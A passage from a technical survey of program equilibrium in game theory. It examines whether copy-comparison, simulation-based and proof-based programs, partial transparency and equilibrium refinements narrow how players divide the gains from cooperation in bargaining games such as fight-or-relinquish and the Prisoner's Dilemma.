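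A lottery can make a fair contract possible, but unequal contracts are still available. Kalai and colleagues consider two people who both want something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each can insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. A contract that awards custody by the toss of a fair coin gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Another contract could use a coin that favours player 1 four times in five, which would pay (2.8, 2.2). Both contracts avoid the outcomes that pay nothing. The players have to agree on the coin's weight before they can use it to settle custody, and their interests conflict over that too.

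### Nash's demand game

If a buyer and seller sign different contracts, there is no sale, even if either contract would have satisfied both. Suppose the seller signs the $410,000 contract and the buyer signs the $450,000 one. The buyer has offered more than the seller asked for, but the sale still fails. Split programs have the same defect. If player 1 submits P(0.3) and player 2 submits P(0.7), each player asks for only 3 of the 10 units, but both programs fight because their texts differ.

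An older model of bargaining does not have this requirement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) introduced the *demand game*, in which both players simultaneously state the payoff they insist on. Each player receives what it demanded if the two demands are jointly feasible, and otherwise both receive a fixed disagreement payoff. In fight-or-relinquish with a shared lottery, demands are jointly feasible if they total at most 10, and the disagreement payoff is 2.

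If agreement requires only compatible demands, there are just as many efficient equilibria. When player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3, a player who asks for more causes disagreement and gets 2, while a player who asks for less gets less. The same holds for every pair of demands that adds up to 10 and gives each player at least 2. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) states the general result that every efficient outcome giving both players at least their disagreement payoffs is an equilibrium, and that other equilibria end in disagreement. In the running example, disagreement is an equilibrium if both players demand 8 or more, because either would have to lower its demand to 2 or less to reach agreement. Nash narrowed the set of equilibria by adding a small uncertainty about which demands are compatible.

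The demand game protects a cautious player, but no split program does. If both players may demand only 3 or 7, a player who demands 3 is certain to get it, since 3 is compatible with either demand. By contrast, P(0.3) gives player 1 only 2 if player 2 submits P(0.7), so a modest split program can fail as completely as a greedy one.

Binmore and colleagues also explain why bargaining need not have so many outcomes when the players cannot bind themselves. In a model by Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and delay makes any agreement worth less to them. A player may threaten to hold out for a large share, but the other can ignore the threat if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it. Under fairly mild conditions, only one division is then possible. If the players are equally patient and can reply to each other almost at once, that division is close to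 equal.

This result depends on the players being unable to commit. As Binmore and colleagues point out, if player 1 could commit to holding out for some share, player 2 could do no better than commit to holding out for the rest, and every division would again be an equilibrium. Following Schelling, they doubt that real bargainers can often make such commitments. Program games assume that players can, since a submitted program will fight after a mismatch even if fighting lowers the player's payoff. This commitment makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also means that the argument for a single division in Rubinstein's model no longer applies.

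### Programs that accept more than one split

More flexible programs correspond less exactly to a single split. A *demand program* accepts any split that gives its owner at least a stated amount. An owner who sets the minimum at 4 might get 4, 5 or 7, because the split also depends on the other player's program.

A demand program works only if the other program can recognise its flexibility. Suppose player 1 submits a demand program with a minimum of 4 and player 2 submits P(0.5). The demand program would accept the 5 units that P(0.5) assigns to player 1, but P(0.5) fights any program whose text differs from its own. If the demand program also fights, each player gets 2. If it instead plays its part in the equal split, it fights half the time for a payoff of 2 and relinquishes half the time for a payoff of 0, so player 1 expects only 1.

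Now suppose that both players submit demand programs, with minimums *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that the programs share any remainder equally. If the minimums add up to no more than 10, player 1 gets

*u*₁ = *x*₁ + (10 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 = 5 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2.

Minimums of 4 and 5 leave one unit to share equally, so the payoffs are (4.5, 5.5). Player 1 can get 5 instead by raising its minimum to 5. As long as the minimums are compatible, a player gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its minimum. The minimums therefore add up to exactly 10 in any equilibrium that ends in agreement. The programs could have accepted many splits, but only one is still acceptable to both. All the efficient splits from (8, 2) to (2, 8) remain equilibria.

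This incentive matters if a program represents someone else's interests. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model the people or organisations that design AI agents to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent negotiating a contract for its user should not "split the difference" if a better deal is possible. A user who followed this advice would raise the agent's minimum whenever the other side was likely to accept it, and the other side's user has the same incentive.

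Flexibility does reduce the loss when players fail to coordinate. For each of three rules, the table gives the equilibrium in which both players randomise when each can ask only for 3 or 7.

| Rule | Chance of agreement | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| The programs must contain the same split | 28% | 2.83 |
| Demands must be compatible, and the players lose any remainder | 36% | 3.00 |
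| Demands must be compatible, and the players share any remainder | 56% | 3.67 |

Under the last rule, for example, each player asks for 7 two-thirds of the time. They clash only when both ask for 7, which happens four times in nine. A player who asks for 3 gets 5 if the other also asks for 3, and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3.67. The more forgiving rules waste less, but all three rules have one equilibrium that pays (7, 3) and another that pays (3, 7).

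*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explains that when programs renegotiate, any conflict over the rule that selects the final outcome can be translated into a choice of how each program renegotiates.

### Different texts with the same split

Each split program proposes one split, but many programs with different source code can propose the same split. For example, an author can rename a variable in P(0.5) or add a blank line without changing the split it proposes.

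With exact text comparison, the players need to agree on the wording as well as the split, as Howard's example of the extra spaces showed. Suppose both have settled on an equal split, but each picks at random from *n* versions of P(0.5). Their texts match with probability 1/*n*, so each player's expected payoff is 2 + 3/*n*, which is 3.5 with two versions and 2.3 with ten. This coordination problem involves no conflict, because both players get 5 from any version they share. Accepting the other player's value of *s*, however, may lower a player's payoff by several units.

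Programs that respond to meaning instead of exact wording can avoid the problem. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces computer programs with strategies written in ordinary language. In each round one player, the dictator, can share a sum equally with the other or keep all of it. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy requires. Glass calls a strategy *intensional* if it reacts to features of the other text that make no difference to behaviour, such as labels or style. A copy-comparison program is an extreme case. The language model can recognise a paraphrase, but it may misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one.

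Glass's game also shows how a game's design can settle the split in advance. Eight of the nine strategies in his initial tournament shared with copies of themselves, and whenever a dictator shares, the rules give each player half. A strategy's author can decide whom to share with and on what conditions, but cannot propose a 70/30 split. Choosing a cooperative strategy in that game therefore does not involve choosing a split.

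### Equilibria that waste some of the surplus

Many program equilibria are inefficient. In one, both programs always fight, and the payoffs are (2, 2). Another uses a shared lottery with three equally likely results: player 1 gets the prize, player 2 gets the prize, or both fight. Each player expects (10 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4. If both players submit a copy-comparison program that runs this lottery, neither can gain by deviating, because a deviator expects at most 2. Together they capture 4 of the 6 units of surplus and waste the other 2.

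A program generally determines both how much surplus the players capture and how they divide it. If the players have already ruled out waste, it determines only the split. Both players have a reason to rule out waste, since for any wasteful equilibrium there is some split program that both would prefer.

Players who agree to stop wasting surplus must still agree on how to share what they save. From (4, 4), both players would gain by moving to P(*s*) for any *s* strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, but player 1 wants to move close to (6, 4) and player 2 close to (4, 6). Neither can make the move alone, because the other's program would punish the change. Two players who start from (2, 2) have more to disagree about, because both would gain from any *s* strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. Players may remain in an equilibrium that both dislike because they cannot agree on its replacement.

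### The apparent exception of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can divide the gains in different ways only if they can randomise. The payoff table itself contains only two individually rational outcomes, (3, 3) and (1, 1), and both players prefer the first. This is why choosing the program that cooperates with its copies doesn't seem to involve choosing a division.

Let *x* be the probability that player 1 cooperates and *y* the probability that player 2 does. Multiplying each payoff by the probability of its cell gives

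*u*₁ = 3*xy* + 0 · *x*(1 − *y*) + 4(1 − *x*)*y* + 1 · (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

The terms in *xy* cancel, which leaves

*u*₁ = 1 + 3*y* − *x*,

*u*₂ = 1 + 3*x* − *y*.

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one and raises the other player's by three. Suppose player 2 always cooperates, so that *y* = 1. Player 1 then expects 4 − *x* and player 2 expects 3*x*. Player 1 does better as *x* falls, but player 2 must get at least its minimax payoff of 1, so *x* must be at least 1/3. When *x* = 1/3, the payoffs are (11/3, 1).

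A copy-comparison program can sustain this outcome. If the texts match, the program cooperates with probability 1/3 when it plays for player 1 and always cooperates when it plays for player 2. If the texts differ, it defects. Player 1 gets 11/3 by complying and at most 1 by deviating. Player 2 gets 1 by complying and can't get more by deviating. Tennenholtz's programs can carry out this agreement without a shared signal, because only player 1 needs to randomise. If player 2 needs a positive reason to comply, raising *x* to 0.4 gives payoffs of (3.6, 1.2) and makes the equilibrium strict.

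The outcome (11/3, 1) is efficient, though very unequal. The efficient equilibrium payoffs run from there through (3, 3) to (1, 11/3), where the roles are reversed. The program that cooperates with its copies selects (3, 3) from this range. Its text contains no number, but it has both players cooperate with probability 1, and this determines the division just as *s* does in a split program.

There are still good reasons to find (3, 3) more obvious than the alternatives. One is that its payoffs add up to 6 units, compared with 14/3 at (11/3, 1).

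How much the total matters depends on what the payoffs measure. Adding them makes sense if they are sums of money. But game theorists usually treat payoffs as measures of each player's own preferences, so each player's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten would leave every equilibrium in place. Mutual cooperation would then pay (3, 30), a total of 33. If player 1 always cooperated and player 2 cooperated only a third of the time, the payoffs would be (1, 36⅔), for a higher total of 37⅔. Choosing the highest total would now favour a lopsided outcome, even though the game is strategically the same.

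Symmetry gives a better argument for mutual cooperation, because the two players have the same options and incentives whatever units their payoffs use. It also supports *s* = 0.5 in fight-or-relinquish. But the definition of program equilibrium does not include symmetry, so in both games the players must adopt it as an additional principle. Symmetry gives less guidance when the players' positions differ, for example when one has a higher minimax payoff or more to gain from an agreement.

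When a program compares texts and carries out an efficient agreement, then, choosing the program is exactly the same as choosing a split. A demand program lets each player set only one side of the bargain, and a program that carries out a wasteful agreement also determines how much there is to divide. Unless the rules of the game fix the terms of sharing, as in Glass's tournament, an explanation of why players submit particular cooperative programs must also explain why they divide the gains as they do.

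## Whether sturdier program designs allow fewer splits

Copy-comparison programs can carry out any split, but only against a program with exactly the same text. Researchers have designed sturdier programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is worded. A sturdier design could ease the problem of division if it sustained only some splits, or if programs written independently tended to settle on the same split. These are separate matters, because a design might sustain every split and still leave two authors to pick different ones.

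### Why text comparison is fragile

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviews Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on several of the sturdier designs. Oesterheld gives an example of two programs that defect against each other although their programmers had the same idea, as with Howard's two versions with different spacing. One program cooperates if the two texts are the same and defects otherwise. The other defects if the texts are different and cooperates otherwise. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but agreeing is much harder for programmers who work at different times on programs that do more than play one simple game.

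Looser tests of an opponent's source code are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

Researchers have no agreed definition of sturdiness. Oesterheld says they mostly treat it as an intuition and prove only that their programs form a Nash equilibrium. A common idea is that a program should respond only to the other program's behaviour. This idea needs care because, as Filan points out, the two programs in Oesterheld's example do behave differently, since each cooperates with its own copies and defects against copies of the other.

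### Programs that simulate each other

A program can find out what its opponent does by running its code. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma and later called it the ε-grounded Fair Bot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability that the programmer chooses.

1. With probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

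When two such programs meet, one may run the other, which may run the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, it contains nine simulations on average and reaches fifty about once in 200 cases. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate for certain.

Now suppose player 1 submits some other program, which cooperates with player 2's Fair Bot with probability *x*. The Fair Bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and player 1 expects

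*u*₁ = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*.

As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with *x*, so player 1 does best by cooperating for certain, however its program is worded.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. He extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single play.

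This design reduces the number of splits, because the program receives only one simulated action. Cooper and colleagues show the effect in a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be charitable and return $4, or be greedy and return $2. Every efficient outcome requires player 1 to send the money. Player 1 could keep the $3, so player 2 must be charitable at least half the time, and the efficient splits run from (3, 3) to (4, 2).

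Suppose the players agree that player 2 will be charitable 60% of the time. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and gets a greedy action, player 2 could be either cheating or following the agreement. Keeping the money in response would break the agreement, but always sending it would let player 2 be greedy every time. The program therefore cannot sustain any efficient split in which player 2 randomises, which is all of them except (4, 2).

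The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In every efficient outcome other than (3, 3), one player always cooperates and the other randomises. The design has too little memory to enforce those outcomes, so mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome left.

It also has trouble with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the number of simulations tends to grow at every level. With ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, and the process ends only one time in nine. A program can avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random, but that simulation may not show whom to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have cheated or may be punishing player 3.

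### Simulation with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program determine the depth of its simulations before running any. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and count the entries before the first one below ε. With ε = 0.1 and a sequence that begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.05, the count is two. Each program then acts as if two rounds of a repeated game had already taken place.

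The program reconstructs those rounds by simulating all the programs, including itself. It gives them the sequence without its first two entries to reconstruct round 1, and without its first entry to reconstruct round 2. A shorter sequence puts a simulated program in an earlier round, so the chain of simulations always ends. The program then applies its strategy to the full history. A simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated, much as a player in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

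With this design, Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the whole folk theorem for any number of players. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain every payoff profile that is feasible with shared randomness and *strictly* individually rational, that is, each player gets more than its minimax payoff.

In fight-or-relinquish, a program for the split *s* can follow the shared signal as P(*s*) does, and fight if the history contains any departure from the plan. Suppose a player who should relinquish fights instead. With probability ε this is the actual play, and the player gains 2. Otherwise it is an earlier, simulated round, so the other program fights in the actual play and the player loses its surplus, σ. Cheating does not pay if 2ε is at most σ(1 − ε), or

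ε ≤ σ/(σ + 2).

An equal split gives each player 3 units of surplus and allows ε to be as high as 0.6. If one player gets only a tenth of a unit, ε can be at most 1/21, and the programs must reconstruct 20 rounds on average. With a small enough ε, this design can sustain every split except (8, 2) and (2, 8), where one player has nothing to lose. Very unequal splits take more computation, but this restricts the players only if the extra computation is a burden.

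The players may not need an outside source of shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could generate a common sequence from random numbers that the players put into them, much as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery. Because these numbers have limited length, the game has a last possible round, and a program that recognised it could cheat safely. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit in practice.

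### What simulation loses without a shared signal

Without shared randomness, each program draws its own random sequence, and cheating becomes harder to catch. A player can submit a program that cheats with probability *q* and bases that decision on a part of its random sequence that stays the same throughout an opponent's simulations. The opponent's simulations then show cheating with probability at most *q*, and their results are independent of whether the player cheats in the actual play.

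Cooper and colleagues illustrate the loss with a harsher trust game. Player 2 can now be fair and return $4 of the $6, or be greedy and return nothing.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players agree on (4, 2), but player 2 is greedy with probability *q*. Player 1's program notices with probability *q* at most and then keeps the money. Player 2 expects at least

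(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*².

With *q* = 1/4 this is 2.25, more than the 2 that player 2 gets by complying, so Cooper and colleagues' standard program cannot sustain this split without shared randomness.

A different pair of simulation-based programs can sustain fair play. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1's program runs it twice with separate random numbers and sends the money only if both runs are fair. If player 2 instead submits a program that cheats with probability *q*, player 2's expected payoff is now (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³, which is never more than 2. Player 1's program can safely run player 2's program twice because player 2's program doesn't run any other program.

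Fight-or-relinquish gives a more striking result. When the players fight independently with probabilities *p* and *q*, copy-comparison programs can sustain the whole curve of best outcomes, where *p* + *q* = 5/4, from (4.5, 2) to (2, 4.5). Now suppose that player 2 replaces its agreed strategy with fighting a small fraction *r* of the time. Player 1's program can punish by fighting, but only about the same fraction of the time. Player 2's payoff changes by approximately

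*r*[(1 − *q*)(10 − 8*p*) − 8*q*(1 − *p*)].

On the curve, 10 − 8*p* equals 8*q*, so this simplifies to 8*qr*(*p* − *q*). It is positive when *p* is greater than *q*, meaning the agreement favours player 1, so player 2, who has the smaller share, gains by cheating. By symmetry, player 1 gains by cheating when the agreement favours player 2.

Only the equal outcome on the curve passes this test, and even then the gain from cheating exactly equals the loss, so the programs need a small margin. For example, if both fight 65% of the time, each gets 3.12 and cheating leaves a player worse off. Some unequal outcomes below the curve are also sustainable, but player 1 can get at most about 3.58 instead of 4.5, and player 2 then gets 2.43.

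So a sturdier design makes the outcome more equal in this game. Cooper and colleagues' example of three pirates shows the opposite. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all three cooperate. A pirate can instead defect to try to get more, or hire a lawyer. The first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. But if at least two pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9 whatever the third does. A single lawyer costs his employer one piece if nobody defects and has no effect if somebody does.

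Any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so copy-comparison programs can sustain a payoff of 10 each. Cooper and colleagues' programs can also sustain this if they share a random sequence and ε is at most 1/5, because the shared sequence lets both other pirates see a defection and hire lawyers together.

Suppose the pirates have no shared randomness and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two notices with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. They have two sensible ways to punish him.

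- **Hiring lawyers.** Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he doesn't, for an average of 13. Overall he expects 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.
- **Defecting.** Pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever he defects. When he cooperates, he gets 10 only if neither of the others is punishing him, which has probability 1/16. Overall he expects 14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 × 1/16, or about 10.66.

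Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments works no better. Pirate 1 gets more than 10 either way, so the agreement fails. The lost outcome is the only efficient one that is the same for all three pirates.

More elaborate simulations do not help here. Cooper and colleagues prove this for all programs that learn about the others only by running them and do not deliberately run forever as a punishment. A program's simulation depth is the length of its longest chain of programs running programs, and it depends on the program's random draws. If a player cheats only at depth *t* or more, another program can detect this only when its own depth is at least *t* + 1.

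Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever his program reaches that depth. Punishing him by defecting fails, because 14 × 3/4 is 10.5, which is more than 10. If the others hire lawyers instead, pirate 1 gains 4 when he defects unpunished and loses 1 when the lawyers act. For the loss to outweigh the gain, pirate 2's program must detect the defection at least three-quarters of the time, so it must reach depth *t* + 1 that often. By the same argument, deterring pirate 2 from defecting requires pirate 1's program to reach depth *t* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time. But *t* was the greatest depth it reaches that often, so no such programs can sustain 10 each.

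What simulation loses therefore depends on whether occasional punishment can deter occasional cheating in a particular game. Fairness plays no part in the condition.

Sturdier designs rule out no important splits when payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games their programs can sustain every strictly individually rational profile that is feasible with independent randomisation. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one such game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by one unit and raises the other's by three. All the efficient outcomes strictly between (11/3, 1) and (1, 11/3) can therefore be sustained again once the programs can remember more than one action. Fight-or-relinquish is not additively separable, because the benefit of fighting depends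 on what the other player does.

Nobody yet knows exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain without shared randomness. For two players, Cooper and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out any strictly individually rational payoff profile that meets a slightly strengthened form of efficiency, but they have not found programs that achieve all of these profiles. They suggest taking several samples of earlier rounds and giving the players different distributions of depth.

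### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. The simplest such design for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation"), cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. According to Oesterheld's 2022 note, Bárász and colleagues first published the design in 2014, and the idea came from unpublished work by Slepnev. LaVictoire, one of Bárász's co-authors, traces their paper to an April 2013 workshop and to attempts to formalise decision theory.

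It is not obvious whether two copies of DUPOC cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about the other's proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that no such chain is needed. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument has four steps.

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
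2. If P has a proof, each program finds that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The proof system can verify step 2 by examining the two programs, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. The argument does not require the two programs' source code to match. As long as the system proves only true statements, an opponent that defects cannot trick DUPOC into cooperating.

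No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that none exists. Critch showed in 2019 that a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself, and Duclaux and colleagues derive the same result in their own proof system when the limit is high enough. But Cooper and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to prove much about an opponent such as a large neural network, whereas a program that simulates its opponent only has to run it.

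Proof search does not reduce the number of splits in fight-or-relinquish. Let L(*s*) be a program that searches for a proof that the other program plays its part in the split *s*, relinquishing or fighting as the shared signal requires. L(*s*) plays its own part if it finds a proof and fights otherwise. Löb's theorem applies to two copies of L(*s*) as it does to DUPOC. A player who submits a program that does not play its part gets at most 2. Every split from (8, 2) to (2, 8) is therefore still an equilibrium, and the program still contains the number *s*.

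### Whether independently written programs settle on the same split

Oesterheld's 2022 note asks whether different sturdy designs cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He considers four.

| Design | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| DUPOC | It can prove that the opponent cooperates |
| CIMCIC | It can prove that if it cooperates, the opponent does too |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and would probably defect against a program that always defects |
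| ε-grounded Fair Bot | With probability ε, or if the opponent cooperates in a simulation |

Oesterheld combines earlier results with new proofs to show that any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, under mild conditions on their settings. Copy comparison is the exception, because it and the other four programs defect against each other.

A short proof shows that DUPOC and the Fair Bot cooperate with each other. If it is provable that the Fair Bot cooperates, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, the Fair Bot does too, either by chance or by copying. So if the Fair Bot's cooperation is provable, the Fair Bot cooperates, and Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that it does.

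Some pairs of programs fail to reach mutual cooperation even in this game. The Fair Bot cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects, so PrudentBot must accept opponents that cooperate with such a program that often. If ε is 0.1 and PrudentBot requires 95% confidence that its opponent would defect against that program, PrudentBot defects and the Fair Bot cooperates only 10% of the time.

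Duclaux and colleagues settle another case, the match between CUPOD and DUPOC, which Critch and colleagues had left open. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, so it is DUPOC with the two actions swapped. Swapping the actions in both programs turns each into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

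Oesterheld's four designs agree with one another because they all aim at the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" is a single action, and their authors all took it to mean (3, 3). In fight-or-relinquish, each author must specify which split counts as cooperation. If player 1 submits L(0.7) and player 2 submits L(0.3), player 1's program needs a proof that player 2 plays its part in the 0.7 split. But L(0.3) can only play its part in the 0.3 split or fight, so the statement is false and a reliable proof system cannot prove it. Player 2's program can't get the proof it needs either, so both programs fight and each player gets 2.

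Simulation does only slightly better. Suppose the players use Cooper and colleagues' design with a shared signal and ε = 0.1, and each again asks for 7. When the signal is between 0.3 and 0.7, both claim the prize and fight. Each program treats this as a departure from its plan and fights in all later rounds. The chance that no earlier round had a clash is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 22%. Each player expects 3.8 in those cases and 2 in all others, for an average of about 2.39. With ε = 0.01, the average falls to 2.04.

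If both programs contain the same *s*, however, Oesterheld's argument should carry over, and a proof-based program should be able to cooperate with one that simulates. Under the sturdier designs, the two programs can differ in wording and even in method, but their authors must still choose the same *s*.

An author might try to avoid this by listing several acceptable splits. Suppose player 1's program tries 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.3, and player 2's tries the same splits in the opposite order. Both players accept all three splits, but every proof search fails and both programs fight. Player 2's program tries 0.5 only after its search for a proof for 0.3 fails, so a proof that it will play 0.5 would have to show that the earlier search fails. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that even one search fails would also prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness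 theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The same obstacle arises for every split that is not first on both lists.

Bárász and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in PrudentBot by letting its second check assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If each later search in the lists may assume that the system used in the previous one is consistent, a proof exists for 0.5, and the programs settle on the equal split. This depends on both programs listing 0.5 second. With only 0.7 and 0.3 on the lists, they would still fight. For programs with a limit on proof length, Duclaux and colleagues link how long a proof that a search fails must be to an open problem in logic, and the outcomes of some pairings they study depend on the answer.

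In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that in games with different kinds of cooperation, a player who cooperates in slightly the wrong way should still get a good outcome. But he adds that it is unclear which deviations should count as harmless, and that this probably depends on the game.

### Programs that can see only part of each other

So far every program has had full access to its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only probabilities over the programs the opponent might be. They prove that if each player can change its program's action without changing what the other program sees, equilibria without randomisation can produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the base game. In fight-or-relinquish, both players would then fight and get 2 each.

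Duclaux and colleagues also test intermediate levels of transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a library of eight programs. They measure transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information it receives removes. In one set of tests, each program cooperates if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. These experiments test whether players cooperate at all, and mutual cooperation always gives them equal payoffs.

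A simple calculation shows how partial visibility could affect the division in fight-or-relinquish. Suppose that the players agree on P(*s*), but each program notices a substituted opponent only with probability *d* and otherwise carries on as agreed. A player whose agreed payoff is *w* can submit a program that always fights. If the other program doesn't notice, the player gets 10 whenever it was due to win the prize and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 2 + 0.8*w*. If the other program notices, the player gets 2. Complying is at least as good if

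*w* ≥ 10/(1 + 4*d*).

Both players must meet this condition, and their payoffs add up to 10.

| Chance of noticing a substitution | Efficient splits that remain |
|---|---|
| 100% | (8, 2) to (2, 8) |
| 50% | (6.67, 3.33) to (3.33, 6.67) |
| 25% | (5, 5) only |
| Below 25% | None |

As programs become harder to read, the most unequal splits disappear first, because a player with a small share has the least to lose if its cheating is detected. If the two programs are equally hard to read, the equal split is the last to survive. But if player 2's program detects a substitution by player 1 only 10% of the time, while player 1's program always detects one by player 2, player 1 must get at least 7.14. The remaining splits run from (7.14, 2.86) to (8, 2), so the player with the less readable program gets most of the surplus.

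## Whether stability requirements pick out a split

A program equilibrium only has to withstand one player changing programs while the other submits the expected program. Game theorists have proposed many stricter tests, known as *refinements*. Nash argued that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know it should have no reason to depart from it (van Damme, *Strategic Equilibrium*, 2002). A theory that allows every split from (8, 2) to (2, 8) does not make a unique prediction.

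Many refinements remove equilibria that rest on incredible threats, meaning threats that a rational player would not carry out. These refinements have no effect in fight-or-relinquish, because the threat there is to fight, which is a player's better action whatever the other does.

### Small mistakes

Requiring equilibria to be strict, so that any player who switches programs gets less, rules out only the edges of the range of efficient splits. It also rules out two programs that always fight, since either owner could submit a different program that fights and still get 2. But the copy-comparison program whose lottery pays (4, 4) is wasteful and still strict, because a player who deviates gets 2 instead of 4.

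Strictness also rules out more robust programs. Suppose both players submit L(0.5), which plays its part in the equal split if it can prove that the other program does too. If player 1 instead submitted a program that plays its part without checking anything, player 2's program would still find its proof, and player 1 would still get 5. A program that accepts many different texts leaves the other player with many equally good replies, so only brittle programs form strict equilibria.

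Reinhard Selten's *trembling-hand perfection* requires each player's program to remain a best reply when the other player has a tiny chance of submitting any program on the menu by accident. This needs to hold for only one pattern of mistakes, as long as every program has some chance of being submitted and those chances can shrink towards zero.

Every strict equilibrium survives if mistakes are rare enough. At *s* = 0.7, for example, player 2 gets 3 by complying and at most 2 by deviating, so deviating loses it at least one unit when player 1 makes no mistake. When player 1 makes a mistake, a different program could earn player 2 at most 8 units more than P(0.7). Complying is therefore best if mistakes happen less than one time in nine, whatever form they take.

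Whether the most unequal splits pass the test depends on which programs the players can submit. If they can submit only split programs, P(0.8) always gives player 2 a payoff of 2. P(0.5) also gives 2, except that it gives 5 if player 1 submits P(0.5) by mistake, so P(0.8) fails the test. If other programs are allowed, player 1 might accidentally submit one that relinquishes to P(0.8) and fights everything else. If this is by far the most likely mistake, P(0.8) is player 2's best reply, and the most unequal split passes.

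### Deviations by several players together

Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium* also requires that no group of players can change programs together in a way that makes every member better off. With two players, this adds only the requirement that they cannot both gain by changing programs together.

The requirement removes all the wasteful equilibria of fight-or-relinquish. Players at (2, 2) or (4, 4) could both switch to P(0.5) and get 5 each. The requirement removes none of the efficient splits, because the payoffs at (7, 3) or even (8, 2) already add up to 10, so no joint change can help both players.

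Few ordinary games have a strong equilibrium. In fight-or-relinquish without programs, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 2, but they could get 3.125 each by agreeing to fight five-eighths of the time. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) adds a *mediator*, a reliable party that follows a rule fixed in advance and can play for anyone who gives it permission. The mediator cannot force anyone to use it.

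Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin for the prize if both players give permission, and fights on behalf of a player who gives permission alone. Both players giving permission is then a strong equilibrium, with payoffs of (5, 5). If the coin instead favours player 1 four times in five, giving permission is still a strong equilibrium, but the payoffs are (8, 2). *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, describes a class of mediators that can support fair and efficient outcomes against deviations by groups. The biased coin shows that stability against such deviations does not require fairness, so any fairness has to come from the mediator's rule.

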